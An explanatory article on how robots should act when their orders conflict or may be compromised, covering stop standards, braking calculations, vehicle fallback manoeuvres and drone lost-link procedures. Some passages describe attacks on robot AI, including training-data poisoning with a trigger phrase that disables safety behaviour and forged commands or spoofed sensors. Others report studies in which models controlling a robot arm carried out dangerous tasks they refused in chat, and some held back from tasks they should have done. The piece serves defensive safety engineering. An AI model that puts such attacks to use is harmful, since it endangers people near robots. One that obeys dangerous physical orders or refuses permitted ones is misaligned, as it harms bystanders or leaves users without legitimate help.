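# Safe standby, escalation and self-isolation when a robot's commands conflict or may be compromised

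## What a robot can do when it cannot trust its orders

A hospital delivery robot takes orders from a scheduling computer and the staff around it, a drone from a pilot over a radio link, and a robot taxi from its passenger and the company that runs it. The maker or owner also builds in standing rules, such as a speed limit or an area to keep out of. These orders and rules usually agree, but sometimes two conflict, or there are signs that an outsider has got into the robot's software, sensors or network. It is then unclear which orders the robot should obey. A person can usually sort this out, given time, but the robot may be halfway down a corridor or thirty metres in the air, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does in the meantime.

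### Conflict and compromise

A command conflict arises when a robot has two or more orders, or an order and a standing rule, that it cannot obey together. This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. *COMMET* (2025), a system for household robots that encounter people while doing chores, has a category for the simplest case, in which a second person tries to command a robot that is busy with a task. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which an order conflicts with a rule or a more pressing duty. A passenger tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, or a patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. Orders can also become outdated. For example, someone sends a robot to collect a box, then a colleague moves the box and sends the robot elsewhere while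 the first order is still in the queue.

A robot is compromised when someone without authorization controls or corrupts its software, sensors, model or communications. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. Many of the large neural networks that now control robots are too big to run on the robot and run in a data centre instead, so an attacker on the connection can send their own motion commands or edit a warning sign out of the camera image before the network processes it. An attacker can also plant text in the model's training data so that a harmless-looking phrase (the paper's example is "for testing only") switches off its safety behaviour. The survey *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) reports that attackers can create false obstacles for a car's lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances, and can inject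 messages into the car's internal network that override steering and acceleration.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) notes that researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robots by 2020, but it also cites a survey that found no major public cyberattack on a humanoid. Ordinary conflicts between honest users are probably much more common than attacks, so a design that treats every contradiction as an attack will raise many false alarms.

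### Why the two look alike from inside

A robot can judge its orders only from its messages, sensor readings and logs. If an intruder sends an order through the proper channel with valid credentials, nothing in the message shows that it is forged.

The TUG, a wheeled robot made by Aethon that carries supplies through hospitals, had this weakness. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, lists five flaws in the server that controls the robots. One let an outsider add users with administrative rights without logging in, and another, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let an outsider take control of the robots. The trade outlet HIT Consultant (2022) reported that the link carrying the commands relied on "absolute trust" between server and robots. A robot would therefore have treated an intruder's order as the server's, and if a nurse had asked for something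 different at that moment, it would have registered a conflict between two legitimate users. The US health department warned hospitals on 13 April in HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022). Aethon fixed the flaws in version 24 of the software, and CISA knew of no public exploits.

Sensor data raises the same difficulty. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes the check in PX4, a common open-source autopilot for drones. The software predicts the drone's state from its last estimate, works out what reading a sensor ought to give in that state, and subtracts this from the reading it actually gets:

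difference = obs − h(est′)

where obs is the reading, est′ is the predicted state and h converts a state into an expected reading. When the difference is too large for the filter's limit (a "test ratio" above 1), the software leaves the reading out. When it has had to leave readings out for some time, it flags a problem, and the flag is the same whether somebody is feeding the drone false satellite signals or the receiver has simply broken. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) gives a starker case. Malicious code hidden inside a lidar unit cut off the sensor's output, and the vehicle went into an emergency stop "indistinguishable from a benign fault".

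For the first second or two, the cause of the problem probably doesn't matter. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, observes that local faults, cyberattacks and unsafe decisions can all end in physical harm, and a person in the robot's path is in danger whichever it is. After that the cause matters a good deal, because different causes need opposite responses. When two honest users disagree, the robot needs to communicate more, reporting the conflict so that one of them can give way, but more communication may be just what an intruder on the network wants.

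Power engineers also have to tell faults from cyberattacks. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that anomaly detectors for electricity systems detect that something is abnormal but don't identify what kind of problem it is, and that operators who mistake an attack for a fault recover badly and stay vulnerable. The industry relies on teams of analysts to compare physical measurements with computer logs by hand, which is slow, and a robot in a corridor has no such team.

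Checking the order itself does not help much either. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a chain of five tests that the roboticists Briggs and Scheutz proposed for a robot deciding whether to adopt a goal. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so right now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether the task would break any norm. These tests are sensible when the order's origin is not in doubt, but a forged instruction to take a drawer of medicine to the wrong ward would pass all five.

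### Five responses

Designers have proposed many variations, but they come down to five things a robot can do.

- It can halt, that is, deliberately end its motion, with or without keeping its power on. A person can also force a halt by hand with an emergency stop, which overrides every other command.
- It can move to a safer state first and stop there. A car leaves the traffic lane; a drone comes down to land.
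- It can ask a human who has the authority to decide. The usual term is escalation.
- It can refuse the disputed order and carry on with the rest of its work.
- It can disconnect. Self-isolation, as engineers call it, means that the robot cuts or narrows its own communications, to keep hostile commands out or to protect other machines from whatever has got into it.

A robot can combine some of these responses, for instance by halting and then asking a person what to do. Others conflict. If a robot cuts its only network link, it can no longer reach the person it might have asked.

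Research on robots run by language models uses a similar set of responses. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,632 tasks built around six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, proceed under explicit safety constraints, recover from a failure unaided, and call for human intervention. Disconnecting is not included because the dangers in the test's scenes are things like a blade pointing at someone, liquid near a socket, or a person with bad intentions giving the order. Such tests can tell us only a limited amount about compromise, because they assume that the picture of the scene is accurate and that the instruction came from the user.

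### Declining is cheap for a chatbot

A chatbot can decline a request by returning text, but a robot's refusal can have physical consequences. Sinha and colleagues draw a similar contrast for attacks, noting that an attack on an ordinary language model typically yields harmful content, while an attack on a robot can cause property damage or bodily injury. A moving robot has momentum and perhaps a load, it occupies space that other people need, and it may be using its motors to stay upright. Stopping is therefore a physical task, and the robot can fail at it. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) deals with a two-legged robot that receives a stop command in the middle of an activity. If its posture doesn't let it come to rest on its feet, the best remaining choice is to damp its joints and go down.

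A prompt from *CATWAY* (2026), a method by which a language model chooses between executing an order, asking about it and refusing it, puts prices on the alternatives. Executing a good order costs 0, and executing one that is unsafe or not permitted costs 20. Asking costs 1 if the order was good and 2 if it was unsafe. Refusing an unsafe order is free, but refusing a good one costs 4. Let p be the probability that the order is unsafe, and suppose that it is otherwise perfectly good. The expected costs are then

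execute: 20p  
ask: (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p  
refuse: 4(1 − p)

Executing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1/19, or about 5%. From there up to 60% the robot should ask, and above 60% it should refuse. With these values, quite a small suspicion is enough to stop the robot from simply obeying. This result depends heavily on the assumption that asking causes little loss. If the loss from asking about a good order is 3 instead of 1, as it might be where the only person with authority is hard to reach, asking is the best choice only between about 14% and 33%. The list also omits the loss from stopping halfway through a movement, which for many robots is the largest.

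Designers cannot assume that a language model controlling a robot will refuse dangerous orders. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, first as text requests and then with a robot arm to control. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18% to 25% of the same tasks when they had the arm, depending on how they controlled it. On the physical robot, only 12 of 214 refusals came mid-task. The rest came before the arm had done anything, when refusing is still nearly as easy as in a chat.

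This seems to conflict with the results of Cui and colleagues, which suggest that models are, if anything, too careful. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, never approved a harmful request, but it held back in 49% of the single-image tasks where it should have gone ahead. It got the whole decision right, meaning the response, the reason and a workable next step, in 56% of single-image tasks and 62% of longer ones. Yet when the same model controlled the arm for Sun and colleagues, it usually identified the object as a spray can and put it on the burner anyway. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably because Cui and colleagues asked for a written judgement about a picture, and judging an action in writing is apparently a different skill from holding back from it.

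### Safe states, and machines that may not stop

A safe state is a condition in which the robot poses an acceptably low risk to people for as long as it remains there. Duration matters because a cart standing in a corridor may be safe for ten minutes but become a hazard when someone needs to get a bed past it. For a humanoid, *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* defines this state as upright, nearly stationary, in stable contact with the ground and within set limits of posture and height. Automated driving uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stopped state that a vehicle must reach when it cannot or should not finish its trip.

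Safe standby is a safe state in which the robot suspends its task but keeps the functions it needs to stay safe and for people to recover it, such as balance, brakes, and perhaps a camera and a way to call for help. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) studied vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, and argued that a robot with no usable instruction should hold still by default. All six trained models in the study acted instead, and adding a sentence to the prompt did not fix this. A robot of this kind that drops a disputed order may therefore start doing something else instead of standing by.

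Engineers commonly use a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence triggers a response, to detect when a link or program has failed. It works well for that purpose but is poor at detecting intruders, because someone who has taken over the server can keep sending the signal. Other detectors look for contradictions or strange behaviour. They sometimes raise false alarms, which are warnings of conflict or compromise when there is none, and they also miss real attacks. Tuning a detector to reduce one of these errors generally increases the other.

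How a robot should respond to a warning depends first on whether it can stop safely. A fail-safe system goes to a harmless condition when part of it fails. The tension in a lift's cable holds the brakes off, so if the cable snaps, the brakes clamp onto the rails. An infusion pump can stop pumping and sound an alarm because most patients can do without it for the few minutes a nurse needs to arrive. If the nurse took too long, the same pump would not be fail-safe. A fail-operational system has to keep working through a failure because it cannot reach a harmless stopped condition. An aircraft in flight is the standard example. Some aircraft systems run the same computation three times and continue with the two results that agree. Another approach is to keep a simple, well-verified fallback program ready to take over when the main controller cannot be trusted.

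A slow wheeled robot indoors can mostly be fail-safe, but a drone cannot until it has landed, and a walking robot is somewhere in between. The older engineering was also designed for accidental breakdowns, not deliberate attacks. Running three copies of a program protects against a chance fault in one of them, but an intruder who finds a security hole in one copy can use it against all three.

### A hospital robot with two orders

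Delivery robots are common in some hospitals. One model, Diligent Robotics' Moxi, is used in more than 25 hospitals across the United States, according to The Robot Report. Dartmouth Health's *Robots deployed at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center will provide faster, safer delivery* describes three TUG robots that carry medicine from the pharmacy to the wards at a medical centre in New Hampshire. Two follow a schedule and the third responds to requests. Their drawers stay locked until designated staff open them in designated places, and they carry no controlled substances. A lock that stays shut when something fails is fail-secure, which is a different aim from fail-safe and sometimes the opposite. Such a lock protects the medicine but can also keep it from a patient who needs it.

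Suppose a wheeled robot like these has left the pharmacy with a drawer of medicine. The fleet server, the computer that directs all the hospital's robots, orders it to Ward A. On the way, it receives an order from a nurse's tablet to go to Ward B. Both senders are authorized to direct it, but it cannot obey both at once. So far this is a command conflict, very likely a routine one between a scheduled round and an urgent request.

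Then an unexplained login appears in the robot's log. An outsider may have created a new account, as flaws in the TUG server once allowed, or a technician may be installing an unannounced update, in which case any warning is a false alarm. The login alone does not show which order to doubt. The order to Ward B is genuine if an intruder controls the server, whereas the order to Ward A is genuine if someone has stolen the tablet. If the login was the technician's, both orders are genuine and still conflict, because both wards are waiting for the same drawer.

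## Stopping at once and waiting

A machine-safety engineer would probably want the hospital robot with two conflicting orders and an unexplained login to stop in the corridor and stay there until someone has investigated. Factories have handled trouble with presses, conveyors and robot arms this way for decades. The robot doesn't have to work out which order is genuine, because while it stands still it isn't obeying the nurse, the server or an intruder posing as one of them. A stop is also simple enough to test thoroughly, and it can run on hardware that the robot's ordinary software cannot affect. That last advantage matters most when the software may be compromised, but it also has the least public evidence to support it.

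### Emergency, protective and normal stops

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the rules for emergency stops on most kinds of machine. A single human action must trigger the stop. It must work at all times and override every other function, without interfering with other protective functions, such as the release of a trapped person. The designer must also make sure that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button, because a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine has no time to wonder whether a sudden halt will drop the load. The designer can, for instance, choose a deceleration that the machine can tolerate, or keep the power on in a magnetic clamp so that it doesn't release the workpiece.

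Once someone has pressed the button, the stop lasts until a person deliberately resets it, usually by twisting or pulling the button back out, and no start command may take effect before then. The reset must not itself set the machine moving, and someone has to give a separate start command afterwards. Otherwise, a technician who released the button while a colleague was still reaching into the machine could injure them. The rule also helps when a robot's orders conflict, because the order that caused the trouble may still be in the queue, and a robot that resumed its queue on reset could carry it out.

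The closest industrial equivalent to a robot halting itself because its orders conflict or its logs look wrong is the protective stop, which a safety device triggers. According to the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires each robot to have at least one protective stop function that external protective devices can connect to. Typical devices are a light curtain across the entrance to the robot's work area or a switch on the area's gate.

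ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of the part of ISO 10218 that deals with the robot itself, covers both of these and a "normal stop". IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the normal stop is for occasions such as the end of a shift. It has to stop the robot without dropping the load, and it should discourage people from using the emergency button as an off switch.

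The new edition's default reliability target is stricter for the protective stop than for the emergency stop. IBF Solutions lists them as performance levels d and c, respectively. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, while level c allows up to three. The emergency stop's target is probably lower because, under ISO 13850, it supplements other safeguards and never replaces them, so the light curtain should have stopped the robot before anyone needs the button. These failure rates cover breakdowns, such as a relay contact welding shut, and do not estimate how likely an intruder is to defeat the stop.

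### Stopping with the power on or off

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power. The Estonian Centre for Standardisation and Accreditation's *Safety of machinery* (2025) contains its current European text, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the categories in short form:

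- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on afterwards.

The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three, according to the trade magazine Control Design.

Category 0 is the easiest to trust because it doesn't depend on the control software. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* explains that in modern motor drives it corresponds to a function called safe torque off. A drive turns a motor by switching current through its windings in a precise sequence. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the motor cannot produce any turning force, whatever the software commands. But the motor can then no longer help with braking. A heavy arm keeps swinging until its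 mechanical brakes stop it, and a cart on a ramp may roll.

A category 1 stop is usually gentler, and often shorter, because the motors do the braking. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work alongside people, uses it for the emergency stop on its e-Series models. But something has to control the braking, which is a problem if the controller may be compromised. SEW-EURODRIVE offers two versions of the function. In one, the drive checks that the motor is slowing at the expected rate and cuts the power if it isn't. The other cuts the power after a fixed delay. With a one-second delay, a hijacked controller could ignore the stop and keep a cart moving at 1.5 m/s, so the cart would travel 1.5 m before the power went off.

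Category 2 suits an arm that is holding something heavy, and it is the closest of the three to safe standby. The motors could start moving the machine again at any moment, so something has to monitor them. ISO 10218-1 has a safety function for this called monitored standstill. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, as the sensor maker Leuze notes, so pressing the red button eventually cuts the power. This works well for most factory arms, but it can make a legged robot fall over.

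### How far the robot travels while stopping

No stop is instantaneous. Suppose that a robot moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes with a steady deceleration a. It travels

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

before it comes to rest. The first term is the distance it covers at full speed before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. For a delivery cart at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 2 m/s², this gives

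d = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.30 + 0.56 ≈ 0.86 m

and the stop takes 0.95 s. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing down helps a great deal:

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.02 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.14 m | 0.29 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.56 m | 0.86 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.25 m | 2.85 m |

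The lowest speed in the table is the most that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 permits in reduced-speed operation, according to IBF Solutions.

The reaction time includes any time the robot spends deciding what to do. If the cart took one more second to compare its two orders, or to wait for a server to reply, it would travel another 1.5 m and need 2.36 m in all to stop. This is a good reason for a robot to stop before it investigates, so that it isn't still moving while it decides.

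The calculation depends on an accurate figure for braking. If a heavy load or a wet floor halves the deceleration, the cart needs about 1.4 m to stop instead of 0.86 m. Designers therefore have to measure how their robots stop, and ISO 10218-1 has a mandatory annex on how to do this. The standard also covers safety functions that limit stopping time and distance.

### Always being able to stop in time

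Roboticists have built a more general rule on this calculation, often under the name of passive safety. The rule is that a robot must never be moving when it touches someone. To keep to it, the robot makes a movement only if it could still brake to a standstill afterwards within the space that it knows to be free. If D is the free distance ahead and the obstacles don't move, the condition is

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ D

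The proof starts with a robot at rest with nothing touching it, which meets the condition. Each time the controller proposes a movement, a checking program calculates whether the condition will still hold at the end of it. If so, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise it brakes, and the previous check has already established that it has enough room to stop. The robot therefore always either has room to stop or is already stopping within the room it has, so it cannot drive into a fixed obstacle. The condition also limits the cart's speed, to about 1.07 m/s at a blind corner where it can see only half a metre of free floor.

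People move, so the free distance must also allow for their movement. Someone walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s covers 1.52 m in the 0.95 s it takes to stop. For the cart to be at rest when they meet, it has to start stopping while they are still about 2.4 m apart. Industrial robots use a version of this called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops as a person comes closer.

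The check does not depend on where an order came from. An intruder could send the hospital robot to the wrong ward, but the robot would still stop for people on the way. If the intruder can't tamper with the checking program, the program limits the harm any order can do, and nobody has to decide whether the order is genuine.

The guarantee, however, covers only collisions with a moving robot. Someone can still trip over a stationary cart or walk into a blade that a stopped arm is holding. If an arm has pinned a person's hand against a bench, stopping may leave the hand trapped, which is one reason ISO 13850 lets an emergency stop trigger other actions, such as reversing. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the robot does its job, since a cart that never leaves its charging station satisfies the condition.

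The proof also assumes that the robot can stand still safely wherever it is, but a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The robot's sensors measure the free distance, so if an attacker makes the lidar miss a person, the check will allow a movement that hits them.

Industry does not always require the rule either. ISO 10218 also permits power and force limiting, which lets a moving arm touch someone as long as the pressure and force stay below set limits. IBF Solutions notes that this has become much more important in practice, because such robots can usually work without a safety fence. All these provisions apply to workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. A designer can use the same methods in a hospital corridor but should be more careful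 about adopting the same limits, because the people there include patients on crutches and visiting children.

### Whether an intruder can reach the stop circuit

In the traditional design, the emergency button is part of an electrical loop that carries current during normal operation. Pressing the button breaks the loop, and a relay then cuts power to the motors. A severed wire has the same effect, so the usual wiring fault stops the machine instead of disabling the button. No software is involved, so an intruder with full control of the robot's computer cannot close the loop again.

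Many modern robots use a safety controller instead, a second computer that handles only stops, speed limits and similar functions. This is more flexible, but the stop then depends on software again. The safety controller is independent only if the main computer cannot change its program or settings. Some manufacturers leave out the separate controller, so a buyer cannot assume that every robot has one. Intel describes a control board for robots that makes it unnecessary.

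A flaw disclosed in May 2026 shows how hard it is to check this independence from outside. Universal Robots' advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes the flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs many of its arms. The software's Dashboard Server accepts commands over the network and passed them to the operating system without filtering them properly, so an attacker who could reach its network port could run commands on the robot without logging in. Universal Robots rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, the same score as the flaw that let outsiders take control of TUG hospital robots, and fixed it in version 5.25.1.

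The attack works only if the owner has switched on the Dashboard Server and the attacker can reach it, which normally requires already being inside the factory's network. CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) describes the product as in use worldwide. GCVE's public record of the flaw (2026) includes CISA's assessment that nobody was known to be exploiting it, but that its technical impact was "total".

That rating does not show whether an attacker could also have defeated the stops. Universal Robots wrote in its advisory that the flaw could compromise "the controller", without mentioning the safety functions. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, said in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that the arm's application layer runs on a general-purpose Linux computer, and that complete control of a single arm "may pose hazards to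 humans". This places the flaw in the part of the system that runs the robot's tasks, but it does not establish whether the safety controller was also vulnerable.

Martin Olesen, who heads software product management at Universal Robots, came closest to answering this in August. He said in *Cobots vs. Hackers* (Dodds, 2026) that collaborative robots have independent safety functions, designed to keep protective stops and speed and force limits working even if the main controller is compromised. He was speaking about such robots in general, and he did not mention the May flaw or give test results.

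The flaw probably exposed the main computer and not the safety controller, but the evidence for this is the manufacturer's description of its own design. Universal Robots' history is a reason to ask for more evidence. In 2017, SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reported that researchers at the security firm IOActive had remotely changed the safety settings of one of the company's earlier robots and disabled emergency functions. A later advisory from CISA, also with a score of 9.8, warned that remote attackers could run their own code on the company's older controllers. Universal Robots may well have closed off the route to the safety settings since then. An independent tester could establish this by taking over the main computer of a current model and checking whether every stop and limit still works.

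A robot that has to decide for itself when to stop needs more than a fully independent stop circuit. If a nurse presses the hospital robot's emergency button, a well-separated circuit will stop the robot no matter who controls the server. But the program that notices a strange login or contradictory orders usually runs on the main computer, and an intruder who controls that computer can keep the program from requesting a stop. Designers can put the detector on separate hardware with a one-way connection to the safety controller, so that nothing on the main computer can block or cancel its requests to stop. This makes a real warning harder to suppress, but it doesn't prevent false alarms or keep attackers from triggering stops on purpose.

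### What European law will require

Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), a comment on the May flaw from the organisers of the industrial trade fair, argued that safety engineering alone is no longer enough now that a robot is also a vulnerable computer. European law is moving in the same direction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and adds a section headed "Protection against corruption" to the essential safety requirements. Manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine will have to record evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. Control systems will also have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard.

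The new rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from a safety equipment maker. They set a goal and let the manufacturer choose how to meet it, so they do not specifically require a separate safety controller. A company could try to comply with a single well-protected computer, but it would have to show that the protection is adequate.

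The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also contains cybersecurity requirements where they affect the robot's safety. On 7 September 2026 the EU recognised it as a harmonised standard, so the authorities presume that a robot built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. But IBF Solutions points out that this recognition is under the old directive, which has no section on corruption. Following the standard may therefore not be enough to satisfy the new regulation on corruption.

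The regulation also mainly covers machinery new to the market, and industrial robots stay in service for a long time. Olesen told Dodds that much of the connected equipment installed in industry predates the newer requirements. Universal Robots recommends putting older robots on a separate part of the network behind a hardware firewall and restricting physical access to the control panel and USB ports.

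## Moving to a safer state before stopping

The braking check that keeps a delivery cart from hitting people assumes that the cart can safely stay wherever it stops. Engineers of cars, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots mostly can't assume this. A car stopped in the outside lane of a motorway is an obstacle, a drone that turns off its motors in flight falls, and a two-legged robot that freezes mid-stride topples over. Whether such a machine can stop safely depends on its location and posture, so it should first get somewhere it can stay and halt there. Getting there requires working brakes, steering, sensors and software, and reaching a better stopping place usually requires more of them to work.

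### Automated vehicles

Road vehicles have the most detailed rules for this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets the vehicle there. It goes like this:

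1. The vehicle detects a reason to stop. It may be about to leave the conditions its maker designed it for (because of fog, say, or the edge of its permitted area), a failure may prevent it from driving properly, or it may have had an accident. A passenger can also request the manoeuvre.
2. It warns its passengers and other road users, for example with its hazard lights.
3. It slows to a standstill "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road, and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It may brake harder after a severe failure. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, it has to manage with whatever still works.
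4. It stays there until its own self-checks, a human operator, or both confirm that the cause has gone.

Once the vehicle has stopped, an operator can ask it to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may be in the vehicle or elsewhere, but the automated system still drives.

The limit of 4 m/s² is roughly half of what a car can manage on a dry road. It gives the drivers behind more time to react but lengthens the stop. By the formula for the delivery cart, leaving out the reaction time, a car at 50 km/h needs 24 m and 3.5 s to stop at this rate. At 130 km/h it needs 163 m and 9 s, and something must still steer the car until it stops.

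ISO (2024) classifies these manoeuvres in its standard 23793-1. In a straight stop (type 1) the car simply brakes, while in an in-lane stop (type 2) it also steers to follow the lane. Stopping on the road shoulder is type 3, and ISO registered a separate standard for it as a new project in August 2024. Each step up needs more of the car to be working, roughly as follows:

| Stopping place | What has to work |
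|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brakes |
| In the lane | Brakes, steering and a way to see the lane |
| On the shoulder | All of that, a view of the traffic beside and behind, and knowledge of where the shoulder is |
| Next exit or parking place | Nearly the whole driving system, including its map and position |

If an intruder may control a car's cameras, stopping in a straight line is the only dependable option, but on a bend this takes the car out of its lane.

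How much the maker should have to provide for such a case depends on what "minimal risk" means. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguished two senses. The "attainable" condition is the one the vehicle can reach given all its limitations, including those of the automated driving system. The "expected" condition is the one the road and the rest of the vehicle would permit, ignoring the driving system's limitations. J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the attainable sense, so a car that has lost its cameras can satisfy the definition by stopping in its lane next to a usable shoulder. Under the expected sense, the maker would have to fit a backup that can still find the shoulder.

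The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted newer rules on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists the text as UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. The UN's term is "mitigated risk condition". In May, a draft amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) was still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the tables.

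The wording in this field has become more modest. In January 2020 the British standards body defined the minimal risk condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, the stated purpose of the stop was only to "reduce the risk of a crash" (BSI, *Minimal risk condition*, 2020). The weaker wording is sensible, since nobody can prove that a particular stop carried the lowest possible risk, but it also gives the authorities a weaker standard to hold a manufacturer to.

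According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises proposed guidance, the UN rules set out when a vehicle must reach the condition but not how it gets there or where it stops. The vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, and could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

The reporting duty is similarly limited. Manufacturers have to report a vehicle that fails to reach the condition when it needs to. In April, SAE, an engineering association, proposed revising the wording on these reports (*ADS*, 2026). According to the proposal's rationale, the draft rules did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place, a term they did not define, or when conflicts occurred on the way. The second omission matters because the manoeuvre itself can injure someone, as in 2023,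 when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed guidance under which every automated driving system that leaves its operating conditions must at least aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

A vehicle travelling faster needs a safer place to stop. UN Regulation No. 157 covers lane-keeping systems that hand control back to a driver and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, according to UNECE, and stopping in lane is often tolerable at that speed. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), added provisions for lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres.

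The EU amended its own rules in March 2026 but did not change the wording on the manoeuvre. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The car must go directly to the minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse or damage. It need not stop for a brief error in its estimated position if it then confirms that it is still inside the permitted area.

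The EU wording does not directly address a suspected intrusion. The 2022 text requires protection against unauthorised access in a separate clause and ties the manoeuvre to failures. A hijacked car that drives normally to the wrong destination hasn't obviously failed. The 2026 text doesn't define misuse. A manufacturer could reasonably treat signs of compromise as a failure, but then the fourth step becomes a problem, because the intruder may control the software that runs the self-checks.

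### A drone that loses its radio link

A lost connection is easier to define than an intrusion, and regulators have been more willing to write rules for it. Germany's regulation on remotely driven cars, in force since December 2025, requires the car to switch automatically to a minimal risk state when the radio connection breaks, according to *Germany*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. Drone makers settled on a procedure much earlier because drones often lose their connection behind a hill or building, or through ordinary interference.

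When the heartbeat signal from the pilot's controller stops arriving, a drone usually hovers in place first, because most dropouts are short and flying home after each one would make it impractical to use. If the link comes back, the pilot carries on. If not, the drone climbs to a preset height that clears the local trees and buildings, flies to its takeoff point, and lands. Operators of large unmanned aircraft also agree the lost-link route with air traffic control before the flight, so that air traffic controllers know where the aircraft will go if the link fails.

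The battery limits how long the drone can hold. Suppose that it has 300 s of flight left when the link drops, that it needs 120 s to get home, and that its designer wants 60 s in reserve for the landing and for surprises. Then

waiting time = endurance − return time − reserve = 300 − 120 − 60 = 120 s

and the drone must leave when it has 180 s left, whether or not it has heard from the pilot.

The return time is the uncertain term. If 120 s corresponds to 1.2 km at 10 m/s in still air, a 4 m/s headwind cuts the drone's ground speed to 6 m/s, so the return takes 200 s and only 40 s remain for waiting. A 5 m/s headwind, still a gentle breeze, lengthens the return to 240 s, and the drone has to leave immediately. In a stronger headwind it can't get home with its reserve intact, and it should land somewhere closer while it still has a choice of places. The drone therefore has to recalculate its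 deadline throughout the hold.

Compromise can reverse this order of preference. Flying home relies on satellite positioning and a stored home point, and an intruder may have corrupted either. An attacker who jams the radio link and then sends the drone false satellite signals could divert it to a field they chose. If the autopilot discarded satellite readings shortly before the link failed, landing nearby is probably better than returning, though it is still a poor option over a motorway or a lake. A descent needs only a height measurement and a view of the ground.

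### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft keeps coasting whatever its computer does, so it can't stop in any useful sense. It can lose power, freeze, or point its antenna away from Earth, and any of these may end the mission. Safe mode protects against these failures and suspends nearly all other activity.

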